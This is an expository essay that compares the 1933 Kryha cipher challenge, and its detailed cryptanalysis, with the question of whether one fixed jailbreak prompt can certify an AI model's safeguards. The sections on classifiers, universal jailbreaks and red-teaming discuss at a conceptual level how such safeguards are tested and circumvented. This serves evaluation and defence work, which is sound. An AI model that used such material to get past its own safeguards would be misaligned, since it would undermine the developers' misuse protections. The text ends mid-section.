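# The Kryha challenge message and whether one fixed red-team prompt can certify an AI safeguard

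## The question and the terms it needs

Alexander von Kryha of Germany invented the Kryha machine, a clockwork device for enciphering messages, in 1924. Its promoters claimed that leading European experts had tried to read its messages and failed. In February 1933 a lawyer acting for the owner of the North American rights sent the US Army one enciphered message as a challenge. A small team under William Friedman, the Army's principal cryptanalyst (someone who reads secret messages without the key), solved it in 2 hours and 41 minutes, according to Lambros Callimahos's *Q. E. D.-2 Hours, 41 Minutes*.

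Companies that build AI models have a similar problem. Their models can do some things that would help a criminal, so the companies add safeguards, meaning any measures that should stop a model from giving harmful help. People outside the companies want to know whether those safeguards work. The easiest test would be to write one jailbreak (an input meant to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) in advance and send it, word for word, to each model. If one test message was enough to judge a cipher machine, can one fixed prompt show whether a safeguard resists jailbreaks?

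### Ciphers and keys

A cipher turns a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. It has a general method, which may stay the same for years, and a key, a setting that the sender and receiver share and can change as often as they like. The receiver uses the key to turn the ciphertext back into plaintext. Anyone who intercepts the ciphertext without the key should learn nothing from it.

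The simplest method is a substitution alphabet, a list that pairs every letter with a replacement. Callimahos gives an example that starts with the word HYDRAULIC, adds the remaining letters in their usual order, and places the result under the ordinary alphabet. A becomes H, B becomes Y, and the word SEE becomes PAA, which still shows the double letter. In a long English message, the most common letter of the ciphertext would very likely stand for E, so an analyst can start to break the cipher just by counting letters.

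One remedy is to change the alphabet with every letter. The Kryha machine did this mechanically. The operator slotted small metal letter tabs into a fixed frame and into a disk that turned against it, read off the replacement for one letter, and pressed a button. The disk then moved on by a number of places that depended on a toothed wheel, and the number varied from step to step. With the wheel at its first position, the disk moves seven places after the first letter and six after the second. Here is SEE again, with the HYDRAULIC alphabet on the disk:

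```
plaintext alphabet   ABCDEFGHIJKLMNOPQRSTUVWXYZ
for the 1st letter   HYDRAULICBEFGJKMNOPQSTVWXZ   S becomes P
for the 2nd letter   ICBEFGJKMNOPQSTVWXZHYDRAUL   E becomes F
for the 3rd letter   JKMNOPQSTVWXZHYDRAULICBEFG   E becomes O
```

The ciphertext is now PFO, and the double letter is gone. (AAA would become HIJ.) Simple letter-counting no longer works, at least on the message as a whole. The machine's key consisted of the order of the letters on the frame and on the disk, how the two lined up at the start, and the wheel's starting position.

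Cryptographers still hold that a cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about its design except the key. This is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who set out six requirements for a military cipher in 1883. One of them was that the system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy could capture it without doing harm. A cipher machine on open sale will reach the enemy sooner or later, and changing a key takes a few minutes, while replacing every machine in service takes a lot of money and time.

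Analysts who study the design before attacking a message are therefore not cheating. The Kryha's own promoters conceded this when their lawyer offered the Army a message to solve with access to the machine but not the key.

Kerckhoffs's principle covers an attacker's knowledge of the design but not the attacker's access, meaning what else they can get hold of. An eavesdropper may have a single intercepted message. A better-placed attacker may be able to choose plaintexts and see how the machine encrypts them, and one with a spy in the cipher room may read the settings directly. A cipher that withstands the eavesdropper can fail immediately against the others, so a claim that a cipher is secure is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker.

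### How a chat model is guarded

A chat model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer a prompt, which is whatever the user types. An ordinary user has what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls query access, meaning they can send queries to a trained model and see its responses. Developers protect these models with layers of safeguards.

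The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. The developer also adds classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block or reroute those they flag as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this setup for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026 with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. When a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older, weaker model.

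Other layers work more slowly. Developers search stored conversations for patterns of misuse, and they try to identify and ban malicious users. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counts identifying and banning such users among the safeguards. Developers can also restrict who gets access to a model. Combining layers in this way is usually called defence in depth. No layer is reliable alone, so the developer hopes that if an attack gets past one, another will stop it.

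A classifier can block safe requests or let dangerous ones through, and a developer can choose which mistake it makes more often. Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four groups: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; higher-risk dual use; lower-risk dual use; and benign uses, such as fixing a well-known flaw. Dual-use requests can serve both defenders and attackers. The company deliberately blocks a large part of the lower-risk dual-use group as well, which it calls a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so fewer dangerous ones do, but some honest programmers are wrongly refused.

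The result of a single prompt is therefore hard to interpret. If the model declines, the tester learns that refusal training or a classifier stopped that wording, but without a notice like the one for Fable 5 may not know which. The slower layers are barely tested, since one message doesn't form a pattern and seldom gets an account banned. If the model answers, the tester may have obtained something dangerous, or only help that falls within the safety margin and that the developer had little objection to giving. Even a harmful answer doesn't show whether monitoring would have caught the same person on the tenth attempt.

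### Jailbreaks and red-teaming

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user that is "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Because this definition is based on intention, it would include failed attempts. In practice, people mostly use the word for successful attempts, but they disagree about what counts as success. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker announced a jailbreak of it and the developer denied that it was one, as SecurityWeek reported in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes are hard to resolve unless somebody has written down beforehand what the safeguards should prevent.

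Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new technique for each one. The AI Security Institute uses "universal jailbreak" for an attack that works across many malicious requests to a given model, but its glossary defines the term more broadly, as an attack that works across many models or many requests. The first definition is the relevant one for judging a particular model's safeguards.

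Jailbreaks range from narrow to universal, with no sharp line between them. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in computer security scores breadth by degree, along with three other factors: how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Anthropic is most concerned about broad jailbreaks, which is reasonable because causing serious harm often takes several steps and a narrow jailbreak may help with only one of them.

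By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, though some jailbreaks took much more work to find than others.

Red-teaming means testing a system by having people or programs attack it with permission. The term is older than chatbots. NIST's *red team* glossary entry defines a red team in computer security as a group authorised to imitate what a real adversary might do to an organisation. For AI, NIST describes red-teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities. Neither definition sets a minimum for skill, time or access. A company can therefore truthfully report that it red-teamed a model whether one employee spent an afternoon on it or outside specialists spent months.

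A red-team test is fixed if the testers choose their attack beforehand and keep it unchanged whatever the system does, and adaptive if they change the attack based on what they learn about the defence. A single prompt sent once is about the smallest possible fixed test.

### What it means to certify a safeguard

Industrial standards define certification more strictly than ordinary speech, where "certified" means little more than "somebody official looked at it". NIST's *Certification* entry, which takes its wording from an international guide, describes a procedure by which a third party gives written assurance that a product or service "conforms to specific requirements". Under this definition, nobody can certify that a thing is good or safe in general, only that it meets specific requirements.

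To certify a safeguard is to give warranted assurance that a stated property holds against a stated class of attackers. A certificate must therefore specify the property, the attackers and the level of assurance. To use invented figures, the property might be that the model gives usable help with writing ransomware in at most one attempt in ten thousand. The attackers might be people with an ordinary paid account who know in outline how the classifiers work and can each spend forty hours on the task. The level of assurance might be that the evidence supports that limit with 95 per cent confidence. A change to any of these makes it a different certificate. If the same attackers have four hundred hours, or a copy of the model to take apart at home, the old evidence may provide very little assurance.

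Certification requires less than proof. ISO/IEC, the international bodies that publish the standard for evaluating the security of computer products, describe the outcome of an evaluation as "a level of confidence" that a product meets its requirements. An objection to a certificate for an AI safeguard therefore has to be that the evidence does not support the confidence claimed. It is not enough that somebody might break the safeguard one day.

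A product can pass a test without being certified. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), treats testing as a way to develop information about whether a product meets its requirements. An attestation, the formal statement that it does, comes later, after someone has reviewed that information and made a decision. The test also has to fit the aim. For example, a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element can't assure a buyer that the pot is electrically safe. A prompt that tests one wording of a request about one forbidden topic seems similarly limited as a test of an AI safeguard.

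The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* apply much the same order of work to AI. Developers should first state what the safeguards must achieve, against which threat actors and on what assumptions. They then describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and only at the end judge whether the evidence and the plan suffice. Reassessment is needed because new jailbreaks keep appearing and can make a sound finding out of date within months. Results on a fixed set of existing prompts count as evidence, alongside red-teaming and automated attacks, but the institute nowhere treats them as a substitute for the final judgement.

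"We found no problem" is also a weaker claim than a certificate, though it can rest on a great deal of work. Before the launch of Fable 5, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and the developer's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. This is far stronger evidence than one prompt could supply. Yet when Anthropic reported this result in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it added that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The two statements are consistent because the first describes the result of a search, and the value of that result depends on who searched, for how long and with what access.

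Approval for release is a decision about what to do, and people can sensibly approve a system that nobody would certify. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale while holding that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, because it judged the remaining risk acceptable given the model's uses. A system can also be denied approval for reasons unrelated to security. The Army also complained that the hand-worked models of the Kryha were too slow, and it would have done so even if Friedman's team had never solved the message.

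## The challenge message of 1933

### A lawyer writes to the Army

Robert C. Birkhahn, a New York lawyer, first wrote to Friedman on 4 January 1933. His client, A. M. Evalenko, had paid $100,000 for the North American rights to the Kryha. Birkhahn said that governments and companies abroad had used the machine for more than two years, and he offered to send Friedman a 200-word message to solve. Callimahos reprints the letters that followed, which are the best evidence of what the two sides agreed to.

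Major Spencer Akin answered two days later for the Signal Corps, the Army branch that handled communications and employed Friedman. He wrote that the Army had already studied the machine, but that regulations prevented him from giving the results to the public. Birkhahn replied on 9 January that he and his client were not "the public", and that as a lawyer he was used to keeping confidences.

On the same day, Birkhahn also asked Friedman about his *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article on codes and ciphers. Friedman had mentioned there that mathematics could show at least one cipher system to be unreadable without its key, and Birkhahn asked whether he meant the Kryha. Friedman explained that he meant a system whose key is a random sequence that never repeats and is as long as the message. As far as he knew, nobody was selling a practical device that worked this way. Birkhahn admitted that he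 was no cryptologist but suggested that this described the Kryha exactly.

A toothed wheel fixed the machine's steps in advance, and the sequence of alphabets repeated after 442 letters. The message Birkhahn eventually sent ran through the sequence more than two and a half times.

He repeated his offer on 16 January, to Friedman and to Akin, and sent Akin a descriptive pamphlet about the machine.

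### Akin's terms

Akin replied at length on 24 January. He had compared the pamphlet with the model the Army had studied "several years ago" and found that the pamphlet described the same machine. The Army had judged that machine unsuitable for two reasons.

The main defect was that the Kryha machine gave too little security for military use. Akin knew that the promoters had a favourable mathematical study by the German professor Georg Hamel, but he dismissed its count of the possible keys as a poor guide to security. The second defect was speed. The Army wanted a machine that could encipher at least 100 letters a minute, or preferably keep up with an average typist, and neither the desktop Kryha nor the small model called the Liliput came close. The pamphlet also described an electric version that reached about 300 letters a minute. Akin called this speed excellent, but he thought it didn't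 make up for the weak security, because the electric version used the same cipher principle as the other two.

He expected Birkhahn to doubt all this. To end the correspondence, he agreed to break with the office's usual practice and attempt a message of about 200 words, on certain conditions. The text had to be a continuous, intelligible statement in good English. Birkhahn had to encipher it exactly as the pamphlet instructed. A second person then had to decipher it on the machine to check that every letter was correct. Akin also asked for three copies, if convenient.

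In return he promised very little. His office would fit the work around its official business and could not say when it would report. The Army made no commitment about what it would do next, whatever the result. If the office could not decipher the message within a reasonable time, that alone would not be grounds for pressing the War Department to adopt the machine. Birkhahn accepted these terms, even though the test could lose him the argument but could not win it.

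### Which conditions helped the solvers

All of Akin's conditions made the message easier to solve, though none was unreasonable. The length probably mattered most, and Birkhahn had proposed it himself; Akin only held him to it. The disk could stand in 26 positions against the frame, so the machine had 26 alphabets. Birkhahn's message came to 1,135 letters, or about 44 for each alphabet, which gives an analyst useful letter counts. A thirty-word order would have supplied about six letters for each.

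Because the message was in good English, its letters would occur about as often as they do in ordinary prose. Birkhahn's text was continuous and intelligible. It opens "The court is unable therefore to perceive" and reads like a judge's opinion, soon turning to earlier cases about the use of a Russian seal. If he kept to 200 words, they averaged nearly six letters each. Real military messages are full of abbreviations, place names and numbers, which distort the usual letter frequencies. But they also contain stock phrases that an analyst can guess, so it is hard to say whether Friedman's team would have found a military message harder to solve.

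The pamphlet condition ruled out changes to the procedure that two users might agree on privately, such as pressing the button twice between letters, as German operators on a commercial link between Berlin and Madrid did from late 1941. Because Birkhahn followed the instructions, the team could rely on the wheel's known pattern of steps and only had to find where in the pattern the message began.

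The check by a second person guarded against operator mistakes. If an operator forgets to press the button once, every later letter is out of step with the sequence the analysts expect. The check also protected the test, because if the Army had failed to solve a garbled text, nobody could have told whether the cipher or the mistakes had caused the failure.

Friedman's team lacked two things that an enemy in wartime might well have had: a second message in the same key to compare with the first, and some idea of what the text was about.

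### 24 February 1933

Birkhahn posted the message on 23 February, and it reached the office in Washington the next morning. Someone stamped it at 11:12, and Friedman wrote "Commenced work" on it. He wrote "Solved" over the last stamp, at 2:43 in the afternoon, and noted that he had taken 50 minutes for lunch. The solution took 3 hours and 31 minutes including lunch, or 2 hours and 41 minutes of work.

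By "solved" Friedman meant that his team had the key. Colonel G. S. Kumpe, the executive officer of the Signal Corps office, wrote to Birkhahn the same afternoon and gave him the two alphabets and the wheel's starting position, which was 15. Kumpe returned one of Birkhahn's copies with the first four lines deciphered and wrote that the rest was clerical work. Quinn (2014) writes in *William F. Friedman*, an article for the US Army, that Friedman sent back "the deciphered message and the keys", but a full translation would have added nothing, because anyone with the key and a Kryha could read the remaining lines and any other message Birkhahn had enciphered in the same way.

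Kumpe also thanked Birkhahn for the chance to test "in a practical manner theoretical studies made some time ago". The Army had apparently done its earlier study on paper, and Akin had told Birkhahn that the machine was insecure before anyone in the office had solved a real message from it. The afternoon's work confirmed that judgement.

On 3 March, Birkhahn wrote to Kumpe to express his admiration, all the more because he had heard that leading foreign cryptanalysts considered the machine secure.

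### The team and its estimate

Three junior cryptanalysts, more skilled than their rank suggested, worked on the message under Friedman's direction. Frank Rowlett had taught mathematics in Virginia, and Solomon Kullback and Abraham Sinkov were mathematicians from Brooklyn. All three had joined in April 1930, and Friedman had trained them for about two years before giving them much other work.

Kullback described this training in *Oral History Interview with Dr. Solomon Kullback* (Farley and Schorreck, 1982). During one hot Washington summer, the three went through about 50,000 letters of telegraph text, counting by hand how often each letter and each group of up to five letters occurred. He called it drudgery but thought it was very good for them. Later they practised on alcohol smugglers' coded radio messages from the Prohibition era. By the time the Kryha message arrived, they had a great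 deal of practice at counting letters, but they still worked with pencil and paper because they had no tabulating machines until about 1936.

They were also used to this sort of job. According to *Dr. Solomon Kullback*, a biography from the National Security Agency, where all three men later held senior posts, they regularly tested cipher machines that companies hoped to sell to the government and never met one they couldn't solve. The biography is the agency's tribute to one of its founders, so it may be a little generous, but it suggests that the Kryha was a fairly ordinary case for them. Quinn writes that Friedman accepted the challenge because he thought it would be a useful exercise for his young team, which fits with Akin's wish to put an end to the letters.

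Friedman assessed the difficulty of the problem in a memorandum to the head of military intelligence, which he drafted for Akin to sign. He described the Kryha as somewhat more complicated than most devices of its kind. He wrote that a single cryptanalyst, however skilful, would need at least 24 to 26 hours to solve such a message. He credited his team's much shorter time to organisation, coordination and "experienced direction", which he himself had provided.

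These figures call for some caution. The memorandum puts the solution "within two and a half hours", which is eleven minutes less than the time stamps allow. Friedman also had an interest in impressing his readers, and the estimate that a lone expert would need 24 hours or more made the team look very good. Kullback recalled that the Signal Corps had hired the three men largely to compile new codes for the Army, and that after three years it had seen little useful output. When the intelligence chief passed the memorandum up to the Army's deputy chief of staff on 28 March, he added that he hoped they could meet the Signal Corps' requests for staff and money. Callimahos writes that the solution brought the section more respect and a larger budget.

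Callimahos later tried the message himself. Working by hand and going through every step of the 1933 solution, he finished in the better part of a working day. This is far less than the memorandum's estimate, but he had large advantages, since he knew which method would work and that the message had an answer. Four people working for 2 hours and 41 minutes put in at most about 11 hours of labour between them. For Friedman's estimate to be right, one person would have needed more than twice as much labour as four people did together. That is possible if the team wasted less time on false starts, but it seems a lot. (Callimahos asks in a footnote whether n men can solve a cryptogram in one nth of the time, and leaves the question open.)

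A single trained analyst who already knew the machine would probably have needed one to three working days to break the cipher. Even three days was too short for the Army, which needed a cipher that would hold up against an enemy's full-time staff.

### Parker Hitt's earlier solution

The International Spy Museum's *Kryha Crypto Machine*, a note on an example of the device, dates the machine to 1924 and the challenge to 1933. Some accounts place the challenge in the 1920s, probably because the machine dates from that decade. The earlier date is impossible, because until April 1930 Friedman's section consisted of only him and one clerk-typist.

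Parker Hitt, an American officer who had written a short early manual on ciphers, solved Kryha messages in 1929, or at least messages that were meant to be Kryha messages. He worked on 19 of them on 2 and 3 December. *Notes on Decipherment of Kryha Ciphers* (Hitt, 1929) records that he assumed they came from a radio station controlled by the State Department and that he used only the first 26 letters of each. He therefore had 494 letters in all, fewer than half as many as Friedman's team had.

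Hitt's material was also better because all 19 messages started from the same setting. Their first letters all came from one alphabet, their second letters from another, and so on. He wrote the messages underneath each other and counted the letters in each column. Three messages began with HWJ, which he guessed was THE. Each correct guess supplied letters for the other messages, and before long he could read phrases such as "Secretary of State" and "the President directs that". He then worked out both alphabets and the machine's steps, and used them to decipher all of the first message. It was an announcement that all stations would use the sentence about the quick brown fox for tests.

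Philip Marks, who transcribed the notes in 2009, doubts that a Kryha machine produced these messages at all. The steps that Hitt recovered match no version of the machine in the literature. The problem is easy to see when the first ten of his 17 steps stand above the first ten that Callimahos lists for the 1924 model:

```
steps Hitt recovered    3  2  3  1  2  3  2  4  2  6
steps of the machine    7  6  7  5  6  7  6  8  6 10
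```

Each of Hitt's 17 steps is exactly four too small. On the real machine, the disk moved by the number of teeth in the active part of the wheel plus a constant, which was four on this model. Whoever enciphered Hitt's messages seems to have known how many teeth the wheel had but not about the constant. Marks thinks they could have used an earlier version of the machine, but considers it more likely that somebody enciphered the messages by hand from partial knowledge. He points out that Kryha was unlikely to have chosen the quick brown fox as a sample text. According to other papers from the same source, Hitt also first saw the machine demonstrated on 7 January 1930, five weeks after he had solved the messages.

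Hitt therefore showed that the machine's principle was weak, though he may not have broken the machine itself. The missing constant is still a weak defence of the Kryha, because Hitt worked out the steps from the messages rather than assuming them, and the same approach should have worked with larger steps.

Hitt evaluated the machine itself early in 1930 and rejected it, according to CryptoCellar's *The Kryha Cipher Machine*, a page on a website about the history of cryptology. He examined the electric version, which CryptoCellar's *Kryha Patents* describes as two electric typewriters joined by a central enciphering unit, and reported that it made many enciphering errors. The pamphlet's figure of 300 letters a minute impressed Akin three years later, but the machine may have performed less well in use.

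Hitt's evaluation may have been the earlier Army study that Akin mentioned, since CryptoCellar calls him "the U.S. Army's Col. Parker Hitt". But Kullback told Farley and Schorreck that Hitt went to work for the telephone company IT&T when he retired from the Army, so he may have examined the Kryha for his new employer. In that case, two groups of Americans had independently found the machine inadequate before Birkhahn wrote his first letter.

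### The machine in wartime

Businesses and government agencies, especially in Germany, went on using the Kryha after its defeat in Washington. Around 1934 the manufacturer brought out a new desktop model that kept the same cipher principle but had an adjustable wheel, on which the user could change the pattern of steps by raising or lowering small screws. CryptoCellar rates this model as somewhat more secure than the one Birkhahn was promoting.

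British and American codebreakers read messages from the machine during the Second World War. John Tiltman, a senior British cryptanalyst, was the first to break German commercial messages enciphered on it, in June 1941. By May 1943 the commercial section of the British codebreaking service had read about 6,000 of them, some 95 per cent of the traffic available to it. American analysts solved messages about Germany's wartime trade with Spain, and by August 1942 they were working on the new model.

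These results are better evidence of how the Kryha performed in service than the challenge message is. The British and Americans had far more material than Friedman's team, but no lawyer had assured them that the plaintext was in good English or checked the enciphering, and the users could add any precautions they liked. Some of these precautions were poor. German agents in Argentina, who used the pocket-sized Liliput, sent instructions for changing its key by radio in their other ciphers. The US Coast Guard was also reading those ciphers, so it could follow the key changes.

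## How the message was solved, and why counting keys misled

### The wheel and its 442-letter pattern

A user of the Kryha could arrange the letters on the frame and the disk in any order, which gave the machine its enormous number of keys. But the toothed wheel of the 1924 model moved the disk by the same sequence of steps in every message, so Friedman's team could find the right key without trying them all.

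The frame is a half circle that holds 26 letter tabs. The disk has 52 slots, so it can carry its alphabet twice, and a complete alphabet always faces the frame. The wheel has 17 sectors, each with one to six teeth, and advances one sector per letter. With the constant of four added, the disk moves five to ten places for each letter.

The 17 steps, as Callimahos lists them, add up to 111. A move of 26 places brings the disk's alphabet back to where it was, so only the remainder after dividing by 26 matters. Since 111 is four times 26 plus 7, the remainder is 7 (mathematicians write 111 ≡ 7 modulo 26). After 17 letters the wheel is back at its starting point, but the disk is seven places further on. If we number the disk's positions from 1 to 26, the first three turns of the wheel look like this:

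```
letters 1 to 9 of each turn
step     7  6  7  5  6  7  6  8  6
turn 1   1  8 14 21 26  6 13 19  1
turn 2   8 15 21  2  7 13 20 26  8
turn 3  15 22  2  9 14 20  1  7 15

letters 10 to 17 of each turn
step    10  5  6  5  7  6  5  9
turn 1   7 17 22  2  7 14 20 25
turn 2  14 24  3  9 14 21  1  6
turn 3  21  5 10 16 21  2  8 13
```

Each number is seven higher than the one above it, with 1 following 26. Because 7 and 26 have no common factor, every column goes through all 26 positions before it repeats. The whole pattern therefore repeats after 17 times 26, or 442, letters, the longest period a 17-sector wheel can give. If the steps had added up to 104, the pattern would have repeated after only 17 letters.

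The Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Kryha Standard*, a German computer museum's catalogue entry, gives the machine's period as 442 but calls the machine very weak. It is weak despite that period because the 442 places in the pattern share only 26 alphabets. Position 1 of the disk, for example, comes up twice in the first turn and once in each of the next two, and every position comes up 17 times in each period. If an analyst treated all 442 places as separate ciphers, each would have only two or three letters of Birkhahn's message, too few to solve it. But knowing the wheel's steps lets the analyst sort the message into 26 groups of about 44 letters, each enciphered with a simple substitution alphabet.

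### Hamel's count

The makers preferred to talk about the number of keys. *Cryptanalysis of a Kryha Machine* (Konheim, 1983) reports that the Kryha company quoted extensively from a 1927 analysis by Georg Hamel, the mathematician whose study Akin dismissed, to suggest that nobody could break the machine. The machine also won a Prussian state prize at a police fair in Berlin in 1926, and two years later it received a diploma from Konrad Adenauer, the future West German chancellor.

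O'Reilly's textbook *Computer Security and Cryptography* reports that Hamel put the number of keys at 4.57 × 10^50 and concluded that only immortals could read a Kryha message without the key. The argument is that the message is safe because an attacker has to find the one correct key and there are far too many to try.

Hamel's figure equals 26! × 26^17 to three digits. The first factor, 26 × 25 × 24 and so on down to 1, is the number of ways to order an alphabet. The second is the number of ways to choose 17 steps if each can take any of 26 values. Hamel therefore seems to have counted one freely mixed alphabet and a wheel whose steps the user could choose. The owner of a machine like Birkhahn's could not choose the steps.

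A count that fits the machine better is even higher. The user can fill the frame in 26! ways, about 4 × 10^26, and the disk in the same number of ways. Turning the disk to a new starting position adds no keys, because it has the same effect as filling the slots in a different order. The wheel can start in any of 17 positions. The product, 26! × 26! × 17, is about 2.8 × 10^54. Some of these keys are duplicates, because rotating both alphabets by the same number of places leaves every pair of letters unchanged. Dividing by 26 to remove the duplicates leaves about 10^53 different keys. A computer testing a trillion keys a second would need more than 10^33 years to try them all.

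Hamel was right about an attacker who tries whole keys one after another, but Akin objected that cryptanalysts don't work like that. He told Birkhahn that the number of permutations was "by no means an index" of a system's security, and that in some cases the two had little to do with each other.

The simple substitution cipher shows what he meant. It has 26! keys, and the same computer would need nearly 13 million years to try them all. Yet people solve these ciphers by hand in newspapers, because they can check part of the key without knowing the rest. Someone who guesses that a common three-letter group stands for THE can check those three letters of the key against the rest of the message before guessing a fourth.

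A combination lock works the same way. Ten dials with ten digits each give ten billion settings, but if every dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 100 tries. A lock with few settings is certainly weak, because a thief can try them all, but one with many may also be weak if the thief can work on one dial at a time.

Others besides Hamel took a large number of keys as evidence of security. *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, a study of the German cipher machine of the Second World War, calculates the machine's huge number of possible settings and argues that this number gave German forces "undeserved confidence" in it.

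### The index of coincidence

To attack the Kryha one part at a time, the team needed an equivalent of the click, a way to tell that they had found the wheel's position while both alphabets were still unknown. A statistic called the index of coincidence provides this.

If all 26 letters are equally common in a text, two letters picked at random match once in 26 times, or 3.85 per cent of the time. In English, some letters are much more common than others. *The Index of Coincidence* (National Security Agency, 1955), a teaching pamphlet, calculates the match rate for English telegraph text. E makes up 13 per cent of the letters, so both letters are E about 1.7 per cent of the time. Adding the same calculation for every other letter gives 6.69 per cent. The index of coincidence is the observed match rate divided by the rate for random letters, so the expected index is 1.73 for English and 1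 for random text.

For a collection of M letters in which a given letter occurs f times, the formula is

```
index = 26 × (sum of f(f − 1) over the alphabet) / (M(M − 1))
```

The pamphlet's first example is a cipher message of 173 letters. Its letters form 14,878 pairs, of which about 572 would match by chance. The message has 1,000 matching pairs, so the index is 1.75 and the message is very probably in a single alphabet.

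A simple substitution only renames the letters, so it leaves the index unchanged. In SEE, one of the three possible pairs of letters matches, and one still matches in PAA, the version in the HYDRAULIC alphabet. In PFO, the Kryha's version, none does. Mixing several alphabets evens out the letter counts and lowers the index towards 1. The analyst can therefore test whether a group of letters all came from one alphabet without knowing that alphabet.

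### Finding the wheel's position

The team first worked out where the wheel had started. They wrote the message in rows of 17 letters, one row for each turn of the wheel, which gave 66 full rows and 13 letters left over. For a given starting position, the list of steps shows which letters share an alphabet and so form a group. The disk's starting position doesn't matter, because changing it renumbers the groups but doesn't change which letters are in each.

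Only one of the 17 possible starting positions is right. If the analyst assumes a wrong one, each group mixes letters from several alphabets, and its index should be close to 1. With the right one, all the letters in a group come from a single alphabet, and its index should be close to 1.73.

In 1933 the team worked down the columns and tallied the letters into 26 groups, moving seven groups along for each new row. Callimahos later described a quicker method that uses a sheet of paper with holes wherever a given alphabet comes up. The analyst lays the sheet over the message, counts the letters that show through, then slides it one place to the right to test another starting position.

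His first placement gave an index of 1.18. The second gave 0.95 and the third 0.97. The fourth gave 1.79.

Under this placement, the fourth letter of the message was enciphered with the wheel at position 1. The three letters before it are at positions 17, 16 and 15, so the message starts at 15, the position Kumpe reported to Birkhahn.

Even with only about 45 letters, an index of 1.79 is unlikely to be chance. By the formula in the NSA pamphlet, the standard deviation, the typical size of chance fluctuations, is about 0.16 for 45 random letters. The first placement's 1.18 is therefore an ordinary fluctuation, while 1.79 is about five standard deviations above 1. An easy check was to move the sheet down one row, which should show the letters of another single alphabet. This second group had an index of 1.92, and all 26 groups together averaged 1.88.

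Individual groups at the correct position, though, scored from 2.96 down to 1.18, and the first wrong position also scored 1.18. If Callimahos had tested the lowest-scoring group first, he would probably have passed over the right answer and had to come back to it.

### Rebuilding the disk

The team now had 26 groups of about 44 letters, each in its own unknown alphabet. Solving them separately would have been slow and unreliable, but all 26 alphabets came from the same disk in different positions, so the team could combine the groups.

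As the disk rotates, the letter J on it comes opposite each letter of the frame in turn. J is common in the ciphertext when it is opposite E and rare when it is opposite Z. The number of Js in each of the 26 groups therefore reflects how common the frame letters are, in the order J passes them. The letter M passes the same frame letters in the same order but starts from a different place, so its counts should rise and fall like J's, shifted by the distance between J and M on the disk.

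Callimahos started with these two letters because they were among the most frequent, with 53 occurrences each. Here are the 26 counts for each, with M's row already shifted by seven:

```
J   2 0 1 4 4 7 0 3 1 5 2 4 1 1 5 1 0 6 0 0 3 0 0 1 0 2
M   0 0 0 5 4 6 0 1 1 4 1 7 2 0 2 2 0 7 0 0 2 0 1 4 2 2
```

The high counts in the upper row are mostly above high counts in the lower row. To measure the fit, the analyst multiplies each count in the upper row by the one below it and adds the products. The total for these rows is 202. Two unrelated rows of 53 letters each would average about 108 (53 × 53 ÷ 26), and without the shift these two rows total only 78.

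He fitted X, Y and F to J in the same way, then added the five rows together. The combined row was a much firmer standard than J's counts alone, and he used it to place A, T, C, E and H. He then added those rows too and placed the remaining letters. It matters to start with the most common letters, because an early mistake would spoil the standard for every later one. Such a mistake is easy to make. In the NSA pamphlet's worked problem, T fits against B in two places, and the wrong one scores higher. The error disappears only after the analyst combines T with another letter.

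The groups were in the order in which the wheel reached them, seven places apart, so the disk's letters also came out in the scrambled order JQXEPSWGIUBNLZAKTYHMRDFOVC. Taking every eleventh letter, and continuing from the start after reaching the end, gives JNFGHEACBDWYXZVURSTQLOIMPK, the disk as Birkhahn had set it up.

This search is small compared with the number of keys Hamel counted. The wheel has 17 positions to test. Once the first letter of the disk is in place, the second has 25 possible places, the third 24, and so on, for a total of at most 325 trials. An analyst who makes no mistakes therefore needs at most 342 trials to find the wheel's position and the order of the disk, although each trial takes some counting and arithmetic. Up to this point, the analyst does not need to know the order of the letters on the frame, which accounts for 26! of the keys.

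### Reading the text

With the disk's order and all its movements known, the analyst can cancel the movements and rewrite the message as if the disk had stood still throughout. All 1,135 letters are then in one simple substitution alphabet. The first row of 17 letters becomes:

```
ciphertext         XYICPNDEAMAPDTRAX
disk held still    MFLNXUVMHRUEJIBLM
plaintext          THECOURTISUNABLET
```

The three Ts, which are X, E and X in the ciphertext, have all become M. L is the most common letter in the rewritten text, so it probably stands for E. This suggests that the opening MFL is THE. The rest is no harder than a newspaper puzzle. Each solved letter also shows where a letter sits on the frame, so the analyst recovers the frame's order while reading. Q, X and Z did not occur in the first 170 letters, and the outer alphabet that Kumpe sent to Birkhahn has gaps where they should be.

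### What a shorter message would have done

Every stage depended on having enough letters. Pommerening, in *Language Statistics*, measured how often a version of the index of coincidence recognises English. He cut a novel into 2,000 pieces of 100 letters and compared them with random text. He set the threshold so that random letters would pass only one time in 20. Nearly every English piece passed, but only about half did when the pieces were 26 letters long.

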